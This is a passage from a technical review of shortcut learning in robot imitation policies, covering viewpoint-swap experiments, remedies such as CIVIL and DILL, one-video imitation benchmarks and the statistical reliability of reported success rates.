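People watched videos of the tests and gave each trial a shortcut score. A trial scored 1 if the robot clearly did the task paired with the viewpoint, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, even unsuccessfully. The degree of shortcut learning is the average of these scores. It is more informative than a success rate, which does not distinguish a robot that goes to the wrong place from one that drops the bowl.

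The researchers tested Diffusion Policy, which receives no instruction; MiniVLA, a small vision-language-action model; and a pre-trained $\pi_0$ that they fine-tuned. With little variety within the groups or a large distance between them, all three relied completely on the shortcut and never succeeded after the swap. With more variety or a smaller distance, they began to succeed. The shortcut behaviour declined before the policies could do the tasks reliably. More bowl positions did not help Diffusion Policy, probably because it had no instruction specifying what mattered.

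However, the researchers increased the variety of viewpoints by widening both ranges around fixed centres, which also brought the ranges closer together, so the experiment does not cleanly separate the effects of variety and distance. They chose the settings to find the point at which each policy's behaviour changed, so the results do not show how common such failures are with ordinary data.

More variety in viewpoints lowered success when it was tied to the task. Increasing the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10, with a separate viewpoint identifying each task, reduced MiniVLA's success after the swap to zero. Someone who moves the camera only between tasks while collecting data would create the same problem.

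On a real robot, $\pi_0$ learned to put a tissue bag on a plate from 20 demonstrations filmed by the left camera, and to put a snack bag on it from 20 filmed by the right camera. Both bags were on the table every time. With the cameras swapped, $\pi_0$ followed the instruction in 20% of trials, and its degree of shortcut learning was 0.6.

Xing and colleagues then added demonstrations of a third object, filmed by both cameras. Success rose to 75% and the shortcut behaviour disappeared, even though the policy had never seen the tissue bag task from the right or the snack bag task from the left. It had apparently learned from the third object that the viewpoint does not determine the task. They report no control with the same number of extra demonstrations of the first two tasks, but those would have kept the misleading pairing of viewpoint and task. Each rate comes from about 20 trials, enough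 to show a large improvement but not to measure it precisely.

### What each remedy has to add

Every remedy has to add information that the recordings lack:

| Remedy | What someone has to supply |
|---|---|
| Connecting demonstrations | Recordings of a shared task in each setting |
| Edited images | The misleading factor, and a way to change it that leaves the recorded action correct |
| CIVIL | The demonstrator's indication of which objects matter |
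| DILL | A list of visual changes that should not affect the action, and a large set of other recordings |

### Editing the images

Xing and colleagues also tried to break the pairing without recording new data. They used ZeroNVS, a model that generates new views of a scene, to show every training image from the other camera's position. This raised $\pi_0$'s success rate after the swap from 20% to 55% and reduced the degree of shortcut learning from 0.6 to 0.15. The real demonstrations of a third object led to a higher success rate, 75%, but with so few trials the difference may be due to chance.

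In another test, where the misleading cues were harder to separate, the robot learned to pick up a banana on a yellow tablecloth, seen from the left, and a watermelon on a bare table, seen from the right. The researchers cut each fruit out of its images, filled in the background, pasted the other fruit in its place and put the original elsewhere as a distractor. This lowered the degree of shortcut learning from 0.8 to about 0.25 on the real robot.

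They do not report how often the robot completed these tasks. The recorded movement still leads to the right place after the edit, but a grip that suits a banana may not suit a watermelon. A robot that reaches for the correct fruit but fails to lift it would still get a perfect shortcut score.

Xing and colleagues did not try either method at the scale of OXE. *OXE-AugE* (2025) edits images on that scale, painting different robots into 16 of the OXE datasets to produce over 4.4 million recordings with nine robot bodies. This matters for shortcuts because the robot's appearance can reveal which laboratory made a recording. Fine-tuning OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ on this data improved success by up to 45% on combinations of robot and gripper that they had not seen.

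That figure is the best case, and it measures adaptation to new robot bodies, not whether a policy follows an instruction that conflicts with the scene. The method edits flat images, so it can show an object in front of the robot when it should be behind, or the reverse. It also assumes all the robots can do a task in much the same way.

Another way to break a pairing is to keep the image and change the instruction, which targets the shortcut more directly because the same image must then lead to different actions. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that all the vision-language-action models it tested kept high scores on LIBERO without any instruction. When the instruction named a new task, seeing the object from the training task made the models tend to revert to their old behaviour.

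The instruction, unlike the viewpoint, is a relevant factor, so changing it makes the recorded action wrong. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) describes two earlier ways to supply a correct action. One generates it with a policy trained on simpler instructions, and the other builds a movement that connects the recordings of the two tasks. The paper's own method uses existing demonstrations of the required skill, such as opening or lifting, to train the policy's response to the changed instruction.

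### Asking the demonstrator what matters

Editing images requires someone to notice the misleading factor first. With CIVIL, Dai and colleagues instead ask the demonstrator to identify the relevant factors. Before recording, the demonstrator sticks small printed markers on important objects so the robot's camera can track their positions. During the demonstration, the person also says what matters, for example "look at the light on the coffee machine".

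Training then has two phases. In the first, a segmentation model finds the marked and mentioned objects, and the software blacks out the rest of each image. An encoder and a policy learn from these masked images, and part of the encoder's output has to match the markers' positions. In the second phase, a new encoder learns to produce the same output from the full images, so the robot needs no markers or spoken explanations when it works alone.

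Dai and colleagues placed misleading objects in four real-robot tasks. In training, a tomato can always stood nearby when the robot had to stir vegetables, and a sauce bottle when it had to scoop meat. At test, they placed these objects at random. Their method, CIVIL, succeeded more often than the two methods they compared it with in all four tasks. One of those methods, Task-VIOLA, uses images of the relevant objects but succeeded less than 15% of the time. This was partly because its object detector failed when the gripper touched something, so its low score is weak evidence about shortcuts.

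A user study compared CIVIL with plain behavioural cloning. Ten people each had five minutes per method to teach the robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. They recorded about 11 demonstrations for behavioural cloning and about 9, with explanations, for CIVIL. CIVIL succeeded in over 77% of tests and behavioural cloning in about 40%, so the explanations helped more than the extra demonstrations would have.

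Not all of this improvement comes from avoiding shortcuts. The cup always started in the same place, yet the robot failed to pick it up in 48% of tests with behavioural cloning and 15% with CIVIL. Clutter may have confused the behavioural cloning policy, but Dai and colleagues also credit the marker positions with making the robot more precise. Eight of the ten participants had worked with robots before, so the study provides little evidence about how well people without that experience would explain a task.

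In one simulated task, the robot learned to pick up a red block from the left and right of a table and then had to pick it up from the centre. With 120 demonstrations, CIVIL nearly always succeeded, while every other method succeeded less than 20% of the time. However, CIVIL's second encoder had also trained on extra images that plain behavioural cloning did not have. These images showed randomly arranged scenes and were labelled with the block's position. They contained no demonstrated actions, but they presumably showed the block in the centre.

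CIVIL also depends on the person identifying the right objects. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that people may forget an essential object or mention an irrelevant one. A forgotten object disappears from the masked images, so the policy cannot learn to use it. Even a perfect explanation leaves some ambiguity, because a marker on a red square shows that the square matters but not whether its colour does. CIVIL would therefore rule out a policy that ignores the square, but not one that pushes whatever is red.

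### Telling the network what does not matter

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes DILL, a method that needs no explanation from the demonstrator. It relies on a fixed list of visual changes that should not affect the robot's actions, such as new viewpoints, backgrounds, lighting, camera noise and blur.

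DILL first trains two encoders on short video clips from 157,661 recordings. The task encoder learns to give a clip the same representation before and after such a change. The domain encoder learns to give different clips similar representations if they have undergone the same change. Another term in the loss discourages correlations between the two encoders' outputs. Uncorrelated outputs are guaranteed to be independent only if they are jointly normal, so Kim and colleagues claim only an approximate separation.

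A vision-language-action model then learns to predict the task encoder's representation of the next part of the demonstration, while keeping its own representation of the present uncorrelated with the domain encoder's output. It chooses actions using the predicted representation and its representation of the present. The encoders are needed only during training.

Kim and colleagues repeated the viewpoint swap on LIBERO's Spatial suite. Five tasks had training views between 10 and 25 degrees and the other five between 55 and 70 degrees. The table shows success rates, and its last column gives the degree of shortcut learning after the swap.

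| Version | Training pairings | New view midway | Swapped views | Shortcut degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68% | 22% | 0% | 0.73 |
| Base model with augmented pre-training data | 82% | 10% | 2% | 0.69 |
| The same, predicting ordinary video features | 76% | 24% | 0% | 0.65 |
| DILL without separating the present | 60% | 44% | 44% | 0.06 |
| DILL without prediction | 50% | 62% | 62% | 0.03 |
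| DILL | 66% | 62% | 58% | 0.05 |

The result in the second row is compatible with the success of Xing and colleagues' generated views because the two kinds of augmentation changed different data. Xing and colleagues changed the recordings that contained the misleading pairing of viewpoint and task. Kim and colleagues added variety to the pre-training data, which did not stop the model from later learning the shortcut from LIBERO recordings in which viewpoint and task were still linked.

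The table also shows that DILL's improvement on the swapped views comes from the separated features, not from prediction. Without prediction, the method did at least as well on those views, and predicting ordinary video features did not help. Prediction did raise success on the training pairings from 50% to 66%.

A real-robot test had a similar result. In training, instructions for red targets came only with the left view, and instructions for blue targets only with the right. After these pairings were swapped, the base model successfully followed the instruction in 29.7% of trials, compared with 80.2% for DILL and 83.3% for a version of DILL that used present instead of future task features. Neither version of DILL showed any shortcut behaviour.

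DILL's results on LIBERO-Plus were more mixed. The comparison below is with a version of OpenVLA-OFT that, like DILL, had no wrist camera. Neither model was trained on LIBERO-Plus images.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | DILL |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.3% | 81.6% |
| Camera | 10.4% | 68.4% |
| Light | 76.8% | 69.4% |
| Background | 93.6% | 70.0% |
| Noise | 49.9% | 68.7% |
| Layout | 69.9% | 55.1% |
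| Robot's starting pose | 38.7% | 21.4% |
| Language | 70.5% | 2.9% |

On average over the four visual changes, DILL scored 69.1% and OpenVLA-OFT scored 57.7%. DILL's lead comes entirely from the camera change. Over the other three, OpenVLA-OFT averaged 73.4% and DILL 69.4%. Comparing DILL with the base model trained on the same augmented data is a fairer test of the method. That model scored 82.0% in the original scenes, almost the same as DILL, but only 38.2% under the visual changes.

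DILL averaged 50.8% and OpenVLA-OFT 58.5% when all seven kinds of change were weighted equally. The paper reports 55.8% for OpenVLA-OFT, apparently because it weights the average for that model but not for DILL. Robustness to visual changes did not carry over to new starting poses, which require different movements, or to reworded instructions.

DILL's score of 2.9% for language may mean that it recognises each task by the exact wording of the instruction, which would be another shortcut. It is unlikely to be ignoring the instruction, because rewording would then have made little difference. Kim and colleagues do not report the base model's score on this test, so the weakness may come from DILL or from the base model.

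The list of changes also limits what DILL can remove. The swap tests used viewpoint, which is on the list. In the real-robot tests, DILL coped with some visual changes that were not on the list, such as cast shadows and moving backgrounds, where it succeeded in 82.0% of trials and the base model in 64.0%. But it would not remove a correlation between the task and the layout of the objects, the starting pose or a particular demonstrator's habits. Kim and colleagues also warn that a background pattern may be irrelevant in one task and part of the goal in another, so a list that suits the first task would remove information needed for the second.

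## The Imitator Benchmark: following intent in a different scene

The remedies in the previous section all change what a policy learns in training. *The Imitator Game*, from August 2026, instead tests a robot that is already trained. In its Imitator Benchmark, the robot watches one video of a person doing a task and must then do that task in its own scene, possibly with different objects. MAGICAL also tested whether an agent could follow a demonstrator's intent in a changed scene, but its policies trained on ten demonstrations of each task.

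The policy now has the form $\pi(a_t \mid o_t, V)$, where $o_t$ is what the robot observes at time $t$ and $V$ is the video. The irrelevant features are in $V$ itself, for example the colour of the person's spoon or the side of the table where the bowl stood. Because the policy gets only one video of the task, it can't compare recordings to find which features can vary. It has to learn this from other tasks, for which its training data paired videos of people with recordings of a robot.

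### From a bowl to a wok

The benchmark describes a scene by the layout of its objects and by each object's appearance, shape and category (what it is generally for). The four levels, L0 to L3, change progressively more of this description. The table applies the levels' definitions to a video of someone stirring soup in a bowl with a spoon. The chopsticks and wok come from the paper's introduction.

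| Level | The robot's scene | What to copy | What to ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | The same spoon and bowl in the same places | The motion | The person's body |
| L1 | The same spoon and bowl in new places | The final state of each object | The path of the hand |
| L2 | A different spoon and bowl | The task, stirring soup | The look and exact shape of the originals |
| L3 | Chopsticks and a wok | The purpose, getting the soup stirred | The choice of tool and vessel, and how the person held them |

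L1 changes a relevant factor, because the robot has to move differently to reach the bowl. L2 covers two kinds of change. A spoon of the same shape in another colour tests invariance, while a spoon with a thicker handle may also require a new grip. The researchers combined both kinds in their results by level, so a low L2 score does not show that a policy depended on colour. They left lighting and camera angle out of the benchmark.

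### The recordings and the judges

The dataset, IG-10K, has over 20,000 paired episodes covering more than 50 tasks and 200 task variants in six domains: households, supermarkets, restaurants, logistics, hospitals and laboratories. About 11,700 pair a video of a person with a recording of a real two-armed robot controlled by a human operator. The other 10,000 reuse those human videos and pair them with a simulated robot. The same video can serve all four levels because only the robot's scene changes.

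In simulation, a program checks whether the objects reach the required state. Ten volunteers with no other role in the project provide the only scores for the real robot. A volunteer sees the human video next to two attempts by different policies in the same scene, without knowing which policies produced them or the level. The volunteer marks each attempt as a success, partial success or failure, rates it from 0 to 10 as an imitation, and picks the better one.

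### Nine models on old and new tasks

The Imitator Benchmark tests nine models. Four are vision-language-action models, which receive a written description of the video. XSkill and UniSkill convert the video into a code for the skill it shows. The other three, ACT, Diffusion Policy and VQ-BeT, are smaller policies that receive a summary of the video from a frozen encoder. Each of these three ran with three encoders, for a total of fifteen variants across all nine models.

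The researchers trained the models on 15, 30 or 45 tasks, with about 50 demonstrations of each task at each level, then tested them on five of the training tasks and five new ones. The table shows success rates in simulation, averaged over the three training sizes where applicable. The last three models use the DINOv2 encoder.

| Model | Training tasks | New tasks, no further training | New tasks, ten demonstrations only | New tasks, pre-training and ten demonstrations |
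|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 73% | 9% | 80% | 85% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 51% | 3% | 21% | 67% |
| RDT-1B | 43% | 7% | 35% | 21% |
| OpenVLA | 29% | 6% | 14% | 20% |
| XSkill | 79% | 10% | 35% | 73% |
| UniSkill | 75% | 7% | 27% | 59% |
| ACT | 81% | 2% | 76% | 84% |
| Diffusion Policy | 67% | 7% | 13% | 54% |
| VQ-BeT | 52% | 13% | 35% | 23% |

Most models did well on the tasks they were trained on, but almost none could do a new task from the video or description alone. Pre-training helped mainly when it was followed by ten robot demonstrations of the new task, and it helped 12 of the 15 variants. Replacing the DINOv2 encoder with VideoMAE reduced success on the training tasks from 67% to 14% for Diffusion Policy, but only from 81% to 72% for ACT.

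The researchers tested four of the models on a real robot. On new tasks without further training, the three that use the video itself (XSkill, ACT and Diffusion Policy) did better than in simulation, with XSkill succeeding in 29% of attempts and ACT in 26%. The paper's summary, which puts every model below 13% on unseen tasks, therefore applies only to the simulation. More pre-training also helped on the real robot. When the number of pre-training tasks increased from 15 to 45, XSkill's success rate rose from 24% to 33% and ACT's from 22% to 30%, while $\pi_{0.5}$ stayed at about 4%, below its 9% in simulation. With pre-training and ten demonstrations, all four models did worse on the real robot than in simulation. XSkill succeeded in 49% of attempts, compared with 73% in simulation, and ACT in 35%, compared with 84%.

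Many of the failures on the real robot involved grip or timing. The thin soup spoon often slipped, or the robot never got hold of it. In other tasks, the gripper closed too early, let go too late or did not lift a mug high enough for its rack. The researchers describe these failures but do not count them.

### Understanding the purpose or carrying it out

According to the paper, performance is stable from L0 to L2 and collapses at L3. The next table shows success rates by level. The real-robot columns average four models, and the simulation column averages all fifteen variants. Cells with three figures show success rates for pre-training on 15, 30 and 45 tasks.

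| Level | Real robot, training tasks | Real robot, new tasks, no further training | Real robot, new tasks, after ten demonstrations | Simulation, new tasks, after ten demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 54% | 18 / 23 / 23% | 34 / 44 / 48% | 52 / 59 / 62% |
| L1 | 55% | 18 / 20 / 24% | 35 / 45 / 45% | 48 / 59 / 58% |
| L2 | 54% | 14 / 16 / 20% | 31 / 37 / 49% | 34 / 36 / 41% |
| L3 | 39% | 19 / 23 / 25% | 23 / 28 / 36% | 47 / 55 / 59% |

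The real robot did have more trouble at L3 with its training tasks and after ten demonstrations. But in both cases, its training had included recordings of a robot using the substitute object. A policy that has seen a robot stir with chopsticks doesn't have to infer from a video of a spoon that chopsticks will also work. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the robot failed to infer intent. It may have occurred because the substitutes are harder to handle.

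Testing a policy without further training is the best test of understanding, because the policy has to infer the substitution itself. In that condition, L3 was no harder than L0 on the real robot. However, each figure comes from only 100 attempts, so small differences mean little, and success was low at every level, which could hide a real difference.

The result for $\pi_{0.5}$ also suggests that the difficulty is in execution. The written description it receives states the person's intent, yet after ten demonstrations its success rate fell from 37% at L2 to 28% at L3. XSkill's success rate fell from 56% to 29%, which accounts for most of the average drop, while ACT's stayed at 33%.

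In simulation, L2 was the hardest level. The researchers explain that the simulated L2 scenes also switch the work to the robot's other arm, and that a substitute at L3 can often be handled much like the original. In a separate simulated test, ACT succeeded at stirring in 5 of 10 attempts at L0 and 8 of 10 at L3. The levels are ordered by how much the scene differs from the video, so a higher level is not necessarily a harder task.

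A control like the one in THE COLOSSEUM would help separate the two explanations. Researchers could train a policy on a single task at L3, without a video, so that it has nothing to infer, and measure how often it succeeds. If it failed as often as the models here, the difficulty would lie in execution.

### Whether the policies need the video

If the scene contains a bowl of soup and a spoon, a policy may guess the task without using the demonstration video. To check for this, the researchers ran the five training tasks in simulation, replacing the video with one of a different task and leaving the robot's scene unchanged. Diffusion Policy's success rate fell from 67% to 3% with a video of a similar task and to 0% with an unrelated one. ACT's fell from 81% to 31% and 30%, respectively. With the similar video, XSkill's fell from 79% to 31% and $\pi_{0.5}$'s from 73% to 15%.

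The video clearly affects what these policies do, but the paper reports no test with the video removed. A wrong video differs from a missing one because it may lead the policy to attempt the wrong task, even if the policy could have recognised the right one from the scene. ACT's 30% success rate with unrelated videos shows that it sometimes succeeded without useful information from the video.

The swap also can't show whether a policy understands the video or just uses it as a label. A policy trained on 45 tasks only has to recognise which one the video shows and perform it. ACT, Diffusion Policy and VQ-BeT receive just four frames, compressed into 256 numbers, which may be enough to identify a familiar task but leaves less room for the details of a new one. Their low scores on new tasks in simulation fit this explanation. Replacing the video with a task number would test it directly. If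 success on the training tasks stayed the same, the policies would need the video only to identify those tasks.

*See Once, Then Act* (2025) found a similar difference between familiar and new tasks. Its model, ViVLA, learns from video with parts of the input hidden. Without this masking, ViVLA did as well on familiar tasks but worse on new ones. According to the paper, the model can complete familiar tasks from what it already knows, even if it understands the video less well.

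### Whether the judges agree

*The Imitator Game* reports no measure of agreement between its volunteers. Only one person judges each screen, and the researchers instead rely on different people judging each attempt three to five times. The paper seems to report too few screens for this. In simulation, 15,000 screens with two attempts each give 30,000 judgements for 36,000 distinct attempts, which is fewer than one per attempt. For the real robot, 5,000 screens give about two judgements for each of the 4,800 attempts.

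Some indirect evidence suggests that the judgements are sound. In simulation, average human success ratings correlated with the automatic scores (0.86), and both fell at L2 and recovered at L3. This suggests that the volunteers did not simply mark down attempts with unfamiliar tools. But averages can agree even when judgements of individual attempts differ, and the real robot has no automatic score for comparison. Judgements may also be harder at L3, where two people could reasonably disagree about whether a different result serves the same purpose. Having a second person judge a few hundred real-robot attempts at each level would show whether people disagree in practice.

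### Other tests of learning from one video

Other researchers report more success with new tasks. *Learning Generalizable Robot Policy with Human Demonstration Video as a Prompt* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that performs new tasks from a human video without further training. *Human2Robot* (2025), which trains on 2,600 synchronised recordings of a human and a robot, reports that one video is enough for new positions, objects and even categories of task. These studies use their own tasks and robots, so their results don't contradict the low scores above. How new a task is depends on what the training set contains.

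How the person moves can also be an irrelevant feature. *One-Shot Imitation under Mismatched Execution* (2024) points out that people often work faster than a robot, use both hands or do two things at once, and that many methods assume they don't. The Imitator Benchmark keeps the difference between how the person and the robot move roughly constant.

*Monkey See, Can Monkey Do?* (Gu, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents RoboReel, a benchmark that tests distractors in a more controlled way. It has ten tasks, such as closing a drawer or stacking cups, and its simulated scenes copy the real table where six people recorded the videos. One set of tests has no distractors, a second has them in both training and testing, and a third adds them only in testing, to both the human video and the robot's scene. The table shows average success over the ten tasks.

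| Policy | No distractors | Distractors throughout | Distractors only at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ with video, evenly spaced frames | 51% | 44% | 24% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ with video, mostly key moments | 50% | 44% | 31% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ with a written description | 19% | 16% | 11% |
| UniSkill | 11% | 12% | 11% |

The middle column shows that distractors lowered the scores of the two video versions of $\pi_{0.5}$ by 6 or 7 percentage points even when training had included them, which suggests that clutter makes the tasks somewhat harder. Leaving distractors out of training lowered scores by another 13 to 20 points. Choosing frames near key moments, such as when the hand grasps an object, reduced this second drop. Gu and colleagues suggest that the other frames add noise when the scene changes.

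The third test adds distractors to both the video and the robot's scene, so it does not show whether those in the video or those in the scene impair the policy's performance. Adding them only to the video would isolate the effect of irrelevant features in the demonstration.

Both benchmarks suggest that watching a video works better than reading a description of it, but neither comparison changes only the input. RoboReel trained the video versions of $\pi_{0.5}$ for 50,000 steps and adapted the whole model, but trained the description version for 30,000 steps and adapted only the part that produces actions. In *The Imitator Game*, $\pi_{0.5}$ did worse than ACT on the training tasks but slightly better on new tasks after ten demonstrations, and the two models differ in much more than their input.

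## How far the benchmarks agree, and what a score can show

The benchmarks differ in what they change and how they score the result, so their numbers are hard to compare directly. The table lists the main imitation benchmarks and experiments side by side.

| Benchmark or experiment | What changes | Kind of shift | Tests responsiveness? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-action tests (2019) | The expert's last action, shown as a cue, becomes the policy's own | Correlation | Not separately | Reward, against a policy without the cue |
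| MAGICAL (2020) | Positions, colours, shapes, number of blocks, physics | Mostly diversity | Yes | Task score from 0 to 1 |
| Factor World (2023) | 11 factors, tested singly or in pairs | Mostly diversity | Partly (table position) | Generalisation gap |
| THE COLOSSEUM (2024) | 14 factors, singly or all together | Diversity | Partly (size, friction, mass) | Percentage change in success |
| LIBERO-Plus (2025) | Seven kinds of change | Mostly diversity | Yes (object positions, starting pose) | Success rate |
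| LIBERO-PRO (2025) | Appearance, positions, wording, task, environment | Both | Yes | Success rate |
| Viewpoint swap (2025) | Which camera view goes with which task | Correlation | Yes (the instruction) | Degree of shortcut learning, success rate |
| LIBERO-MOR (2026) | 22 disturbances of inputs, actions and scene | Diversity | Partly (physics) | Retained success |
| Imitator Benchmark (2026) | Layout, appearance, shape, category of object | Mostly diversity | Yes | Success rate, volunteers' ratings |

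Most of the large robot suites test new appearances, and few break a correlation that the designers know is in the training data. The clearest exceptions are the viewpoint swap and the tests in LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO that pair a familiar scene with a different instruction. A low score on a new appearance therefore doesn't show why the policy failed. If a policy fails on a new tablecloth, it may have used the old one as a cue, or the unfamiliar image may have disrupted its encoder.

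### Scoring rules

Let $s_0$ be a policy's success rate before a change and $s_1$ its rate afterwards. Researchers report $s_1$, the generalisation gap $s_0 - s_1$, or retained success $s_1/s_0$. THE COLOSSEUM uses percentage change, which is retained success minus 100%. The first two policies below are invented, and the other two are vision-language-action models from LIBERO-MOR.

| Policy | Before | After | Gap (points) | Retained success |
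|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak policy | 10% | 9% | 1 | 90% |
| Strong policy | 90% | 70% | 20 | 78% |
| AVA-VLA | 95.00% | 49.67% | 45.33 | 52.29% |
| CogACT | 94.00% | 58.33% | 35.67 | 62.06% |

The gap and retained success are useful only alongside the success rates they are calculated from. The weak policy fails nine times in ten but scores better than the strong one on both measures. A policy that never succeeds has a gap of zero, and its retained success is undefined.

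AVA-VLA leads CogACT in the undisturbed test but trails it on all three measures once disturbances are added. Chen and colleagues present this as a change in ranking, but AVA-VLA's undisturbed lead is 190 successes to 188 in 200 episodes each, effectively a tie. CogACT's lead under disturbance is 8.7 percentage points over 13,200 episodes per model. Those episodes reuse the same 200 combinations of task and random seed, so they contain less information than 13,200 independent episodes would. Roughly a third of that lead comes from a single disturbance, distracting text in the instruction, under which AVA-VLA almost always failed. On the ten visual disturbances alone, CogACT still leads by 57.3% to 51.2%.

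Averaging percentage changes over tasks can even reverse the sign of the result. With a recoloured table, PerAct's average success in THE COLOSSEUM fell from 34.5% to 30.4%, a relative loss of 12%. Averaging the separate percentage changes for the 14 tasks with some success in the original scene gives a gain of 3% instead. Success on the drawer task rose from 28% to 80%, which counts as +186%, while no task can lose more than 100%. Pumacay and colleagues describe their measure as a percentage change averaged across tasks, which could mean either calculation.

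The gap and retained success also depend on what the original score measures. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network that uses a task number instead of reading the instruction. It scored 99.0%, 100.0%, 98.8% and 92.4% on the four LIBERO suites, within a percentage point of the best published result on three of them. They tuned the network for each suite and reported the best of several checkpoints, which favours it a little. A model can therefore score highly on LIBERO whether or not it understands language, so a high score isn't evidence that it does.

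Jiang and colleagues also examined CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot carries out chains of five instructions. Its official test always puts the blocks in the same places, while the training data varies them. When the researchers drew new positions from the training range, the model X-VLA completed 3.14 tasks per chain instead of 4.17. If a robustness test moved the blocks and also changed the wallpaper, comparing its score with the official one would make this loss look like an effect of the wallpaper.

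Scores are comparable only if the policies had the same training data. SimplerEnv doesn't restrict this data. X-VLA succeeded there in 92 of 96 trials after broad pre-training, while Jiang and colleagues reached 91 of 96 with much smaller policies, one per task, trained on demonstrations recorded in the simulator under conditions very close to those of the official test. THE COLOSSEUM avoids this problem by prescribing 100 demonstrations per task, recorded without the benchmark's perturbations.

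### How precise the numbers are

The real-robot tests in Factor World had 12 trials for each new setting, with two or three settings per factor. A success rate of 80.6% with new distractors therefore means 29 successes in 36 trials, and 83.3% under new lighting means 20 in 24. For a success rate $\hat{p}$ in $n$ independent trials, the 95% Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

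*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) tabulates this interval for ten trials, where five successes are compatible with any true rate from 24% to 76%. For Factor World it gives:

| What changed | Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 32 of 36 | 88.9% | 75–96% |
| Lighting | 20 of 24 | 83.3% | 64–93% |
| Distractors | 29 of 36 | 80.6% | 65–90% |
| Table texture | 19 of 36 | 52.8% | 37–68% |
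| Camera angle | 11 of 24 | 45.8% | 28–65% |

The order within the first three rows could easily be due to chance, as could the order of the last two. All six differences between the first three rates and the last two are significant at the 5% level when tested separately. But five rates allow ten comparisons, and dividing the 5% by ten to allow for this (the Bonferroni correction) leaves only the two differences that involve the background significant. The data support a division into mild and severe changes, but not a full ranking. They also don't show that any of the three mild changes did harm, because none of those rates is significantly below the original 91.7%.

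These intervals treat the trials as independent, and they apply only to the settings tested. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hands and how researchers evaluate them, points out that a claim about unseen objects depends on how many objects the researchers tried, not on how many trials they ran. By the same reasoning, 36 trials with three backgrounds provide a sample of only three for a claim about unseen backgrounds. The review also notes that THE COLOSSEUM reports no intervals.

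According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing a true success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 independent trials per policy, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. Xie and colleagues ran 1,440 real-robot trials in total, enough to estimate four success rates with 356 trials each. In simulation, Yang and colleagues advise at least 100 episodes per task for claims about single tasks. With 100 episodes, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ±10 points, and the difference between two such rates has a margin of about ±14 points.

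Researchers can run fewer trials by checking the results as they come in and stopping once the evidence is strong enough, using a test designed for this. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) describes one that needs up to 32% fewer trials than earlier methods. Researchers can also reduce the number of trials by recording partial progress as well as success, which *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) combines with early stopping. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports a case where 18 trials were enough to establish a difference using a continuous score, while using only successes and failures would take 80.

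Running both policies from the same starting scenes also helps, but only if the researchers publish the paired results. Suppose policy A succeeds in 480 of 500 scenes and policy B in 485. If B solved every scene that A did and five more, the difference is 2.2 standard errors. If B solved all 20 scenes that A failed but failed 15 that A solved, the difference is only 0.8. The averages are the same in both cases, which is why Jiang and colleagues, working from published averages, could confirm that a claimed record on LIBERO was statistically significant in only 19.8% of cases. For most of the rest, the averages don't settle whether the record was significant.

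Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) did a more careful analysis in *LIBERO-RIG*. They changed the robot's cameras, controls and mounting in 11 ways, each at five strengths, and ran 500 episodes per condition. They also resampled the tasks, because a ranking can depend on which ten tasks a suite contains. $\pi_{0.5}$ ranked first on all four suites, but on the Long suite it stayed first in only 65% of the resamples.

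### Why distractors are mild in some tests and severe in others

With new distractors, the robot in Factor World kept 88% of its original success rate, and the models in LIBERO-MOR kept 78% on average. In THE COLOSSEUM, PerAct kept 79% but RVT kept only 43%, so much of the disagreement comes from one model. PerAct and RVT trained on the same demonstrations and faced the same kinds of distractors, so the training data and the size of the change cannot explain the difference between them. Pumacay and colleagues suggest that PerAct is more robust because it receives the complete 3D scene, while RVT receives rendered images. This is only a possibility, because each model was trained only once.

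Training data probably explains part of the difference between benchmarks, because Factor World's demonstrations included distractors and THE COLOSSEUM's did not. Even within Factor World, two training sets of the same size led to 75.0% and 44.4% success with new distractors. Pumacay and colleagues also attribute the difference to a lack of pre-training on real-world images, but Factor World's simulated policies were trained from scratch, and distractors were still among the less harmful changes for them.

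The choice of measure also affects which agent looks more robust. PerAct has the smaller generalisation gap, losing 7 percentage points while the robot in Factor World lost 11, but it looks less robust on retained success.

In LIBERO-MOR, small changes sometimes lower success more than large ones. $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 97% of undisturbed episodes, 75.5% with one added object, 82% with three and 93% with five. JPEG compression that is normally almost invisible (quality 90) reduced its success to 74.5%, and faint noise to 74%. It is hard to see why one extra object or slight compression should do more harm than five objects. Chen and colleagues mention chance and changes in the robot's path as possible reasons. If the test procedure itself lowers success, the average of 78% overstates the harm that distractors do.

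### Why pairs look harmless and combinations ruinous

In Factor World, most pairs of changes were about as hard as the harder change alone. In THE COLOSSEUM, applying every change removed at least 75% of success. These findings sound contradictory, but the real-robot results from Factor World lead to a similar prediction. If each of the five changes independently removed its own share of successes, the robot would retain

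$$0.576 \times 0.499 \times 0.908 \times 0.879 \times 0.969 \approx 0.22$$

of its original success when all five occurred together. That is a loss of 78%, or a success rate of about 20%. If only the hardest change mattered, the rate would be 46%. Xie and colleagues tested only pairs on the real robot, and both pairs combined a new table texture with a mild change, for which the two predictions are close together. A few dozen trials with all five changes would probably settle the matter.

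Much of the conflict comes from what each benchmark uses as its baseline. Factor World measures performance under a pair of changes against performance under the harder change alone, while THE COLOSSEUM measures performance under the full combination of changes against performance in the original scene.

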